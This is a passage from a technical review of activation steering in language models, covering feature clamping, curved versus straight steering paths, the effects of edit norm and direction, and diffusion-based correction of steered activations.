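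Raising one such feature doesn't move an activation along the curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one feature per day, whose direction points from the centre to that day. A Tuesday activation has the Tuesday feature at 1 and the rest at zero. Turning it into a Thursday activation requires lowering the Tuesday feature to zero and raising the Thursday feature to 1, but clamping only the Thursday feature leaves the Tuesday feature at 1.

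| Thursday feature clamped to | Day the result points towards | Angle from Thursday | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wednesday | 51° | 1.25 |
| 3 | Thursday | 19° | 2.94 |
| 10 | Thursday | 6° | 9.83 |

At the feature's natural maximum, the clamped activation points to the wrong day. Higher values turn it closer to Thursday but move it much further from the circle. This gives experimenters another reason to use strong clamps, because the clamped value has to outweigh the one the text already supplies. The numbers are only illustrative, because real features overlap and don't each match a single day.

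Bhalla and colleagues use this geometry to explain why steering with single features is often weak or brittle, but they didn't test the explanation by clamping a feature. They made PCA edits instead, and these changed the model's outputs smoothly.

They also found that an experimenter can't easily tell which features cover the same curve. For colours, days and temperature, grouping features with similar directions didn't recover the right sets, but statistics on which features are active together did. In many pairs of features that tile a curve, one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Clamping one feature therefore doesn't turn off the features that are normally inactive when it is active, and doesn't raise the ones that are normally active with it.

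### Straight and curved paths between real values

The most detailed test of curved steering is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the SAE paper. They used simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, with 49, 84, 48 and 909 questions respectively. For each task, they did the following:

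1. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at layer 28 on the last token of each question and reduced it to 64 coordinates with PCA.
2. They averaged the activations of questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day, month, letter or age.
3. They fitted a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through these averages in order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
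4. They chose two answers and marked 50 points along the curve between their averages and 50 along a straight line.
5. They inserted each point into the model on 16 prompts and recorded the probability of every possible answer.

They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, especially for ages, where the correlation was 0.36.

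To measure how unnatural an output p is, Wurgaft and colleagues compared it with the nearest point q on the curve of ordinary outputs, using

D = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

D is zero if the two outputs are identical and grows as they overlap less. The *energy* of a path is the sum of D over its 50 points.

| Task | Energy of curved path | Energy of straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
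| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths had 2.8 times as much energy on average. An output split evenly between two days has a D of 0.35 when the nearest natural output gives one of those days all the probability. The 50 outputs on a straight weekday path together had less energy than three such outputs, so most of them were probably close to natural, and the unnatural ones were probably confined to a short stretch of the path.

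The outputs fit this interpretation. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

A perfect circle would explain only part of this. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, an activation would be just 0.22 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, so the weekday signal would be less than a quarter of its usual size and other influences could outweigh it. But as the activation moved along the line, its direction from the centre would still pass through Tuesday's and then Wednesday's, so it wouldn't skip them. The jumps suggest that the real loop bends through more than two dimensions, or that the later layers respond to position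 on it in a more complicated way.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 outputs along the curve of ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and didn't use the activation curve, but the paths it found bent towards that curve. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for a straight line. The scores were similar for months and letters but lower for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

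This is good evidence that the curve matters to the later layers, but it doesn't show that activations must stay near the curve to produce natural outputs. On three of the four tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty to keep the search from drifting towards activations of unusual length. They describe this drift as a shortcut. So activations well off the curve can apparently also produce natural-looking answers, as we would expect if leaving the distribution is often harmless.

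Similar results appeared in two other settings. When Llama learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from a long prompt, moving along one axis of a fitted surface changed the model's position on that axis with little effect on the other. In a small video model of a car in a valley, editing the activations along a straight line gave blurred or ambiguous images of the car, while editing them along a curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

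### Did the shape of the path make the difference?

The straight and curved edits in Llama differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in shape. For curved paths, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. For straight paths, they replaced all 4,096 numbers with a point between two averages. This erased whatever was specific to the prompt, which could account for some of the unnatural output.

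*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same four tasks and at the same layer, with both edits confined to 64 coordinates. It also introduced a method that learns a curved path from the model's outputs.

| Comparison | What the straight path replaced | What the curved path replaced | More natural path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues, spline | Whole activation | 64 coordinates | Curved, on all four tasks |
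| Oozeer and colleagues, spline | 64 coordinates | 64 coordinates | Almost no difference |
| Oozeer and colleagues, learned path | 64 coordinates | Whole activation | Curved for weekdays and months, straight for letters and ages |

With both edits confined to 64 coordinates, the weekday energies were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the spline. The straight path was slightly more natural for months and ages. (These energies aren't directly comparable with those of Wurgaft and colleagues.)

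This doesn't refute the case for curvature, because neither edit steered the model well. On weekdays, the target was the most likely token at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs, with an average probability of 5%. An edit that barely changes the output will look natural whatever path it follows. On months, the target was always the most likely token at the end of both paths, but the most likely token was a month at fewer than a fifth of the points along the way. It is unclear why the spline worked much worse here than it did for Wurgaft and colleagues.

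The new method trains a small network to encode activations so that the distance between two encodings reflects how much the model's outputs differ. It then searches for the shortest path by this learned distance. It needs a list of the relevant tokens, such as the seven days, but no labels for individual prompts and no information that the days form a loop. For the days of the week, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the distance exactly by differentiating through the model's last layers, and the resulting paths were nearly identical to those found with the learned distance.

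The learned path steered more strongly than the other two on every task. It gave the target a final probability of 20% for weekdays and 79% for ages, compared with 5% and 14%. Its energy was 12 times lower than the better alternative's for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but about 50% higher for letters and almost three times as high for ages.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that much of the extra strength may come from replacing the whole activation. On weekdays and months, they trained similar networks within the 64 coordinates, and none of those networks steered the model. Isolating the effect of curvature would require comparing straight and curved paths that both replace the whole activation. They list this comparison as follow-up work.

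Their data consist of at most a few hundred distinct facts per task, each paraphrased many times, so the activations form clusters. They fit a curve to these clusters but claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation can be learned, not that a true smooth manifold exists. Bhalla and colleagues similarly write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

There is no day between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the spline between them crosses a gap between two clusters, where there may be no natural activations. Curved edits can therefore be off-distribution too, even if they stay closer to natural activations than straight ones do.

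### Curveball steering

The studies above use concepts whose order is known in advance. *Curveball Steering*, by Raval, Song and colleagues, applies the idea to behaviours such as power-seeking, whose shape nobody knows in advance.

Raval and colleagues first tried to measure curvature. They trained a group of autoencoders, networks that compress activations into short codes and decode them again. They used these to estimate the *geodesic distance* between activations, which is the length of the shortest path along the learned surface. They then divided this distance by the straight-line distance for 500 random pairs of activations on each of four behaviours. The ratio should be 1 on a flat surface, and it is 1.57 for opposite points on a circle (half the circumference divided by the diameter). Many of the measured ratios were well above 1, and they differed between behaviours.

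These ratios don't establish curvature. According to the paper's appendix, the straight-line distance is measured between the compressed codes, while the geodesic distance is measured in activation space. If the decoder tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even in a flat space. If it stretched some directions more than others, the ratio would also vary between pairs without any curvature.

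The steering method uses *polynomial kernel PCA*. Ordinary PCA works with weighted sums of an activation's coordinates, while the kernel version also includes their squares and products. For example, the equation of a circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, becomes linear if x₁² and x₂² are treated as coordinates. Moving in a straight line in this larger space can therefore correspond to moving along a curve in activation space.

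To steer, the method maps an activation into 20 kernel PCA coordinates and shifts it along the line between the averages for the undesired and desired behaviour. It then approximately maps the result back to activation space and adds back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates missed.

Raval and colleagues tested this on artificial data lying on spheres, where they could set the curvature. At low curvature, Curveball and linear steering performed about the same. At high curvature, the linear edits ended up as much as three times further from the data. Curveball approached the target at least as well as linear steering in 72.9% of conditions.

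Two features of this test exaggerate the role of curvature:

- **Edit size.** They raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere but used the same range of strengths throughout. The strongest edit was a fifth of the radius on the largest sphere and 40 times the radius on the smallest. Linear edits would overshoot a small target even if it were flat.
- **The return step.** Curveball mapped its results back by taking weighted averages of existing data points. An average of natural points can't end up far outside them, however strong the edit, so the method had a built-in limit that linear steering lacked.

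They then steered two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The paper describes its baseline direction as the difference between the averages for the two behaviours, though it often calls the baseline linear PCA steering. The top four rows of the table show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The bottom four show how much steering raised a language model's rating of open-ended answers, out of 100.

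| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

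Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, linear steering did better in five, and they tied in one, which is a more mixed record than the consistent improvement the abstract describes. Linear steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but greatly changed the tone of its open-ended ones. This could mean that the behaviours are strongly curved in Phi, or that the linear baseline was poorly tuned for the multiple-choice questions. The scores don't measure fluency, so they can't show whether Curveball avoids the nonsense that strong linear steering produces.

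Where Curveball does help, the reason may be that it changes some activations more than others, even at a single strength setting. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, it tended to make larger edits to activations that were further from their counterparts with the desired behaviour. A linear method could also adjust the size of its edit to each activation, so the benefit may not come from curvature.

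### How common is strong curvature?

Researchers have described curved or otherwise structured representations for perhaps fifteen concepts, while a large SAE can have tens of millions of features. Nearly all of the concepts studied are quantities or ordered categories, such as dates, temperatures and positions in a text, and researchers chose many of them because they expected a particular shape. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy, two common steering targets, to future work, and say it is unclear whether a single geometric shape is the right way to describe such concepts.

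Broader measurements of curvature give mixed results. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates local curvature in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and finds very small values, around 0.00001, at every layer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds substantial curvature in how a model represents the probability distribution of a number it is predicting, even where a linear method can read the distribution's mean locally. It also finds that the surface for the mean and spread together isn't the sum of a curve for each, so an experimenter can't always set the two independently. The paper covers only numerical tasks.

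These findings are compatible, because a surface can be nearly flat over short distances and still bend over longer ones. Braun, reviewing earlier work, similarly concludes that models almost certainly don't encode every feature as a direction, but that a direction is a good approximation for some features over a useful range. Goodfire also accepts that steering in a straight line works when a concept lies on one.

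### Beyond the end of the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the general problems of linear steering, including incoherent text and side effects, come from treating a curved space as flat. But their edits were quite different from a strong clamp. They moved between two values of a concept the prompt was already about, edited one token, and measured the next-token probabilities. A clamp often introduces a concept the text doesn't mention, and it acts on every token of a long answer. Repetition and gibberish develop over many tokens, so these experiments couldn't have detected them.

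The most important difference is that the weekday experiment interpolated between natural activations, while a clamp at ten times a feature's observed maximum extrapolates beyond them. Every path in the experiment started and ended at an average of natural activations, and the clamp has no such endpoint. The fitted curve gives a path from Tuesday to Thursday, but continuing around the loop leads back to Tuesday, and no point on it corresponds to ten times as much Thursday.

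An open curve doesn't help much either. The spline for ages ends at 100, the highest age in the data. Wurgaft and colleagues used a natural cubic spline for this task, which has no bend at its ends, so the standard way to extend it past 100 is a straight line. Curved steering would therefore become linear steering beyond the natural range, where strong clamps operate.

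## Does the size or the direction of the edit cause the failures?

A strong clamp may fail simply because the added vector is so long that it outweighs the rest of the activation. This explanation doesn't require curved regions, and it would apply even to a perfectly chosen direction. If it is correct, edits of the same size should do about the same damage in any direction, which researchers can test.

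### What rescaling does to a large edit

Each layer of a transformer first rescales a copy of the residual stream's activation to a standard length, a step known as *normalization*, and computes its output from that copy. The model rescales the activation once more before it chooses the next token. A layer's output therefore depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length.

Suppose an activation has a norm of 100 and an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. The new norm is √(100² + 50²), or about 112. After rescaling, the original content has 100/112, or 89%, of its former share. If the added vector has length 300, the new norm is 316 and the original content keeps only 32%. In general, if η is the length of a perpendicular edit divided by the norm of the activation, the original content keeps a share of

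1/√(1 + η²).

| Edit length ÷ activation norm (η) | Share of original content left | Angle the activation turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 99% | 8° |
| 0.5 | 89% | 27° |
| 1 | 71% | 45° |
| 3 | 32% | 72° |
| 10 | 10% | 84° |

All the original content shrinks by the same factor, including the topic, the grammar and whatever else the model needs to continue the text.

At extreme strengths, the rescaled activation points almost exactly along the steering vector, whatever the prompt. If the edit applies at every token, the later layers receive nearly the same input at every position. Those layers' outputs stay close to their usual size, so they barely change an activation that contains such a large vector. The model then draws each token from almost the same distribution, and if one token dominates that distribution, the text repeats it. This could explain why Claude 3 Sonnet repeated a single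 token endlessly when Templeton and colleagues clamped features to 100 times their maximum.

There is some direct evidence that rescaling limits steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Placing the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's rescaling step largely closed the gap. This evidence comes from one model, where the problem was weak steering rather than gibberish.

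Natural differences between activations are usually much smaller than the activations themselves. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that reads both images and text. The model's activations had average norms of about 244 to 391 at three layers, while the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes had a norm of 33 to 59. Adding that difference once reduces the rest of the activation's share of the total norm by 1%. An edit with the same norm as the activation would be about seven times larger than the natural difference, and the paper predicts that such an edit would produce degenerate text.

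A push of the same length can be a small edit in one model and a large one in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average activation norms of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered. If an activation of average norm were pushed 100 units in a perpendicular direction, its original length would be more than 99% of its new length in Qwen and Gemma, but only 33% in Llama. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the length of an edit as a fraction of the average norm at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each activation's own norm instead, which also keeps the proportion constant from token to token.

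### How the output changes with strength

As the feature for hair showed, a strong push can trap a model in repetition without damaging its internal state. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which the edited activation goes straight to the final step that scores the possible next tokens. Let p(z) be the probability of token z without steering, and let M(z) be its average log probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Adding α times the mean-difference vector changes the probability to

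p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The logarithm of p_α(z) changes at a rate of M(z) minus the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M. A token's probability therefore grows until the average overtakes its own M, and then it falls. Only the tokens with the very highest M keep rising.

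For example, if three tokens start with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90% and have M values of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities become 41%, 50% and 9% at α = 2. At α = 5, the first token has 94%, and the second, which also fits the concept, has dropped to 6%. As the strength goes from moderate to high, the model goes from choosing between several suitable words to nearly always choosing the same one.

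Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than those of related tokens, which leaves a useful range in between. They found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that no layers follow the edit, so their theory can't describe damage to later processing. But a purely linear account also predicts a useful range before the repetition begins.

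*Why Steering Works* explains the same decline by departure from the activation manifold. It introduces a *validity* factor D, which describes how well the later layers can still use an activation at steering strength m:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. The formula has separate constants for positive and negative steering. With m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1, for example, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 5, 0.5 at 10 and 0.1 at 30. The paper then models two quantities:

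- **Preference**, the log-odds that the model favours the concept over its opposite, is (am + k)D(m) + b.
- **Utility**, the log-odds that it gives a valid answer of either kind, is k′D(m) + b′.

These curves usually explain more than 95% of the variance in the measurements they were fitted to, but they transfer less reliably to new examples. For steering vectors on AxBench concepts, preference curves fitted to the training examples explained 65% to 80% of the variance on new ones, and in one test on another dataset they did worse than a constant prediction of the average.

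Harm from leaving the manifold remains an assumption here, because the paper fits the curves to steering strength and never measures the distance from natural activations. Rescaling alone would produce curves of the same form. If the steering vector v is perpendicular to the activation x, the share of original content left after rescaling is

1/√(1 + m²‖v‖²/‖x‖²),

which is D(m) with m₀ = 0, p = ½ and L = ‖x‖²/‖v‖². Suppose the model reads preference and utility along two fixed directions of the rescaled activation, and that steering doesn't move it along the utility direction, as the paper also assumes. The two formulas above then follow exactly. Preference rises in a straight line and levels off, and utility peaks near zero, which are the shapes that the paper reports. A good fit therefore can't distinguish harm from leaving the manifold from simple dilution.

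### Separating angle from length

If the failures came from making activations too long, steering could avoid them by rotating each activation towards the concept without changing its norm. *Spherical steering* does this by rotating each activation along the shortest arc towards the concept direction. *Angular steering* rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the assumptions behind these methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They described each activation by its norm and its *concept score*, the cosine between the activation and the concept direction. The score is 0 if the two are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way.

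They first tested whether the concepts are encoded in an activation's direction or in its norm. For truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, they trained linear classifiers on whole activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on norms alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one sentiment dataset, accuracy went from 92.5% to 92.4%. Classifiers trained only on norms scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For these concepts, the information is in the activation's direction.

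They then compared six ways of steering with the same mean-difference direction, three-quarters of the way through each model:

| Method | Edit to each activation | Keeps the norm | Same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds a fixed multiple of the direction | No | No |
| Additive, renormalized | Does the same, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| Matched additive | Adds as much as the token needs to reach a target score | No | Yes |
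| Spherical | Rotates to the target score | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | Rotates every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical | Rotates to the target score, then multiplies the norm by β | Only if β is 1 | Yes |

For an activation with norm r and concept score c, matched additive steering reaches a target score γ by adding the direction

r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

times. If c starts at zero, the edit lengthens the activation by 5% for a target of 0.3, 15% for 0.5 and 40% for 0.7.

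Aparin and Gaintseva measured fluency using the steered models' *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They divided it by the unsteered model's perplexity, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. The table gives the average ratios for scaled spherical steering.

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (norm kept) | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
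|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer than normal almost halved the perplexity compared with keeping its norm, and 1.2 was the best value in all 70 comparisons. The desired behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four values of β.

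These results suggest that restoring the norm is not a full remedy. Spherical steering restores it exactly, yet at high strength it harmed fluency more than matched additive steering, which points each activation in the same direction but lets its norm grow. A longer norm isn't a full remedy either, because perplexity was still 83.5 times the normal level, which means the model had lost most of its ability to predict text. Changing the angle affected perplexity far more than changing the norm. Raising the target score from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by about 90, while the best change of norm at 0.7 reduced it by a factor of 1.8.

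The norm matters even though every layer rescales its input, because the layer adds its output to the stream, which isn't rescaled. If all the activations have 1.2 times their usual norm, the next layer computes the same output as before, but that output is 17% smaller relative to the activation it is added to. A larger norm therefore weakens the later layers' response to the edit, which may be why it helps. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. That is harder to reconcile with rescaling, which removes the extra length before a layer computes anything.

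The results are less clear for methods that use one strength for all tokens. Ordinary additive steering and its renormalized version differ only in norm, yet they performed almost identically. Fixed rotation also keeps the norm, but at high strength it damaged fluency much more than renormalized addition did. Renormalized addition turns long activations less than short ones, whereas fixed rotation turns them all by the same angle. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has an unusually long activation, so the two methods turn it by very different angles.

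In a final test, Aparin and Gaintseva held the norm and the concept score constant and rotated only the rest of the activation, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity still rose by 22% to 23% on average, so changing the direction of the remaining content does harm on its own. The increase was 15% to 21% for rotations towards random directions and 32% to 43% for PCA directions, though each range comes from only two test settings.

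### Edits of equal size

A more direct test of size compares different edits that distort the activation equally. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this test in Qwen3-1.7B with three SAE features, whose labels concern philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. They subtracted either one feature's direction at a strength of 1,000 or all three at 500 each, which gives a combined vector of length about 955. As a control, they subtracted 50 random directions at 1,000. The prompts were three questions about the model's interests and three everyday tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

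All three edits left the activation at nearly the same norm and angle relative to the original, but they didn't produce the same output:

| Edit | Norm ratio | Cosine to original | Placeholder text | Loops or very short text | Diversity of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

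The placeholder column counts answers that keep the form of a recipe or set of instructions but have meaningless codes in place of the content. One recipe listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Diversity is the variety of words compared with unsteered text, where 1 means no change.

The three-feature edit produced placeholders in 9.7% of answers, compared with 0.25% for edits in random directions. Four of its seven cases came from the recipe prompt, but the difference holds within that prompt, where the three-feature edit produced placeholders in 4 of 12 answers and the random edits in 2 of 400. The difference between editing one feature and editing three is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. But the random edits caused the most loops and reduced diversity as much as the single-feature edit did.

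To check whether any three features would have the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three whose combined vectors had almost the same length. None of these sets produced placeholder text in 360 answers. The share of answers with loops or very short text ranged from 8.3% to 54.2%, a more than sixfold difference between edits of nearly equal length.

Two other models showed larger gaps between features and random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three features broke 58.3% of answers to everyday tasks, while edits of the same size in random directions broke 1.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting three features broke 5 of 24 answers and subtracting one broke 3 of 24, while random directions broke none of 120. When the Llama features were amplified instead, the loop detector flagged no answers, but the three-feature edit still cut word diversity to 0.42 of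 its usual level, compared with 0.94 for random directions.

The direction of an edit must matter as well as its size. The norm ratio and the cosine together determine how far an activation has moved relative to its original length, and the three edits in Qwen moved activations about equally far but produced text that differed in coherence. Dilution can't explain the differences either, because all three edits left about 64% of the original content after rescaling. For a perpendicular edit, that share equals the cosine. The effect of direction fits the evidence that later layers respond more sharply to feature directions than to arbitrary ones.

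The comparison doesn't rule out harm from leaving the distribution, because two activations can be equally far from their starting point but differ in how unnatural they are. Subtracting three features at once might produce an activation that is especially rare in ordinary text. But random pushes probably produce especially unnatural activations too, as the dispute over SAE errors suggested, and they did the least damage in Gemma and Llama. Anyone defending the off-distribution explanation would have to say which departures from the distribution cause the failures, and why.

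### Sharp directions

A small difference in direction between two steering vectors can also matter. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a model's response changes most abruptly. They defined a loss that is low when the first generated token signals the desired behaviour, such as "I" at the start of "I can't help with that". They then estimated the *Hessian* of this loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, and called the 15 directions with the greatest curvature *sharp*. Sharpness measures the curvature of the loss, so a direction can be sharp even if natural activations lie on a flat surface.

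The sharp part of an ordinary mean-difference vector made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Removing 5% leaves a vector that is 97.5% as long and points within 13 degrees of the original. Azizi and colleagues compared the original vectors with cleaned ones, which lacked the sharp part, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers scored the text for positive sentiment, honesty or refusal of harmful requests. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions. In one layer of Mistral 7B, cleaning the vector raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unsteered model refused 78% of harmful requests, the original vector lowered this to between 36% and 44%, and the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%.

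The edits had almost the same length, so their size can't explain these differences. Part of the improvement may come from a poor starting point, because a vector meant to increase refusal was reducing it. But in the four refusal conditions where the original vector had the wrong effect, cleaning it helped by 23 to 38 percentage points more than reversing its sign.

In another of the paper's results, steering along the sharp part alone left the undesired first token more likely than the desired one on 53% to 100% of prompts. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random vectors did the same on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions.

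The sharp directions barely overlapped with the leading PCA directions. The average cosine between the two sets was 0.077, about the same as for random sets, so keeping an edit within the leading PCA directions wouldn't necessarily avoid the sharp ones. The experiment measures how sensitive the model is to each direction, not how natural the steered activations are, so it neither assumes nor tests the claim that leaving the distribution causes the harm.

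### The cylindrical account

Braun found that a vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain this while keeping fixed concept directions. They drop only the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, an assumption that cannot hold under superposition.

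For each prompt, they define an ideal *axis*. It runs from the activation on the original prompt to the activation on the same prompt with an added instruction to include the concept. A general steering vector v, averaged over many examples, only partly follows this axis, so it splits into

v = v_axis + v_perp,

where v_perp is the part perpendicular to the axis. On their account, v_axis carries the text towards the concept, and v_perp can speed this up or hold it back, depending on which other concepts it contains. If the axis is the centre of a cylinder, v_perp points outwards, and only some outward directions, the *sensitive sectors*, help to produce the concept.

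In a test with 100 concepts in two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, v_perp was reduced in steps from full size to zero. Keeping more of v_perp made both the concept and broken text appear at lower edit strengths. The output was most stable when v_perp was removed entirely.

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size, because shrinking v_perp also shortens the whole vector. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 to the axis, removing v_perp leaves an edit only 30% as long at the same multiplier. Both the concept and the broken text would then appear only at higher multipliers, whatever the edit's direction. Comparing vectors of equal total length would isolate the effect of direction.

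The account also implies that nobody can predict a prompt's sensitive sectors from its axis. Different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so two prompts can have the same axis but respond differently to the same push. Gao and colleagues found that prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similarly strong pushes before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.03). This agrees with their theory, but any other unmeasured difference between prompts would also produce a correlation near zero. Gao (2026) concludes in slides for a conference talk, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, that average trends are reliable but outcomes on single prompts are not.

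Like the work on sharp directions, these experiments don't measure how far steered activations are from natural ones. But the axis ends at a natural activation, the one the model produces when a prompt asks for the concept. Moving the right distance along the axis therefore brings the activation to a state the model can reach without steering, so the off-distribution explanation would also predict that edits along the axis are stable.

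## Does bringing activations back to their distribution repair steering?

If strong steering produces nonsense because it makes activations unnatural, then making them natural again while keeping the intended change should restore fluency. This is the most direct test of the off-distribution explanation, because it starts from a single edit and tries to change only how natural the resulting activations are. Edits of different sizes or directions may differ in other ways too. However, a correction can also weaken the edit or erase information about the prompt.

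Luo and colleagues ran this test on two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their network, the *Generative Latent Prior*, learns the distribution of natural activations from a very large sample, without assuming that activations are sums of directions.

### Learning the distribution

The prior is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to remove noise from activations, and to do that well it has to learn what activations usually look like. Take a natural activation z₀, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and mix it with random noise ε:

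zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

At t = 0 the mixture is the original activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives zₜ and t and predicts ε − z₀, which is the direction the mixture moves in as t grows. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, û. Removing noise means following the prediction backwards in small steps, from t to a slightly smaller t′:

zₜ′ = zₜ + û(zₜ, t)(t′ − t).

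Starting from pure noise, these steps generate a new, artificial activation.

Luo and colleagues trained their priors on activations from the middle layer of each Llama model, collected as the model processed a billion tokens of web text. The largest prior for the smaller Llama had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama itself.

They checked the priors with the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. Two samples of real activations differ a little by chance, and the distance between them is the lowest a prior can be expected to reach.

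| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated by the largest prior | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions of real activations | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The prior came closer than the SAE even though it started from noise and the SAE started from real activations. But in the larger Llama, where most of the steering tests took place, the prior's distance was 2.3 times the floor, only slightly better than the SAE's 2.7. The measure also compares only means and covariances. Artificial activations that match natural ones in both would score close to the floor, yet Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers process such activations differently from natural ones.

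In a second check, Luo and colleagues mixed the 8-billion-parameter model's real activations with an equal share of noise, denoised them with the prior and put them back. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. They suggest that SAE reconstructions are less natural. Another possible explanation is that the prior keeps more of the original activation. Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size, but Luo and colleagues don't compare their two methods at equal error size.

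### Correcting a steered activation

To repair an edit, Luo and colleagues denoise the steered activation instead of pure noise:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation and rescale the coordinates as in training.
2. Mix the result with noise at t = 0.5, so that each makes up half of the mixture.
3. Denoise from t = 0.5 to t = 0 in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and pass the result to the later layers.

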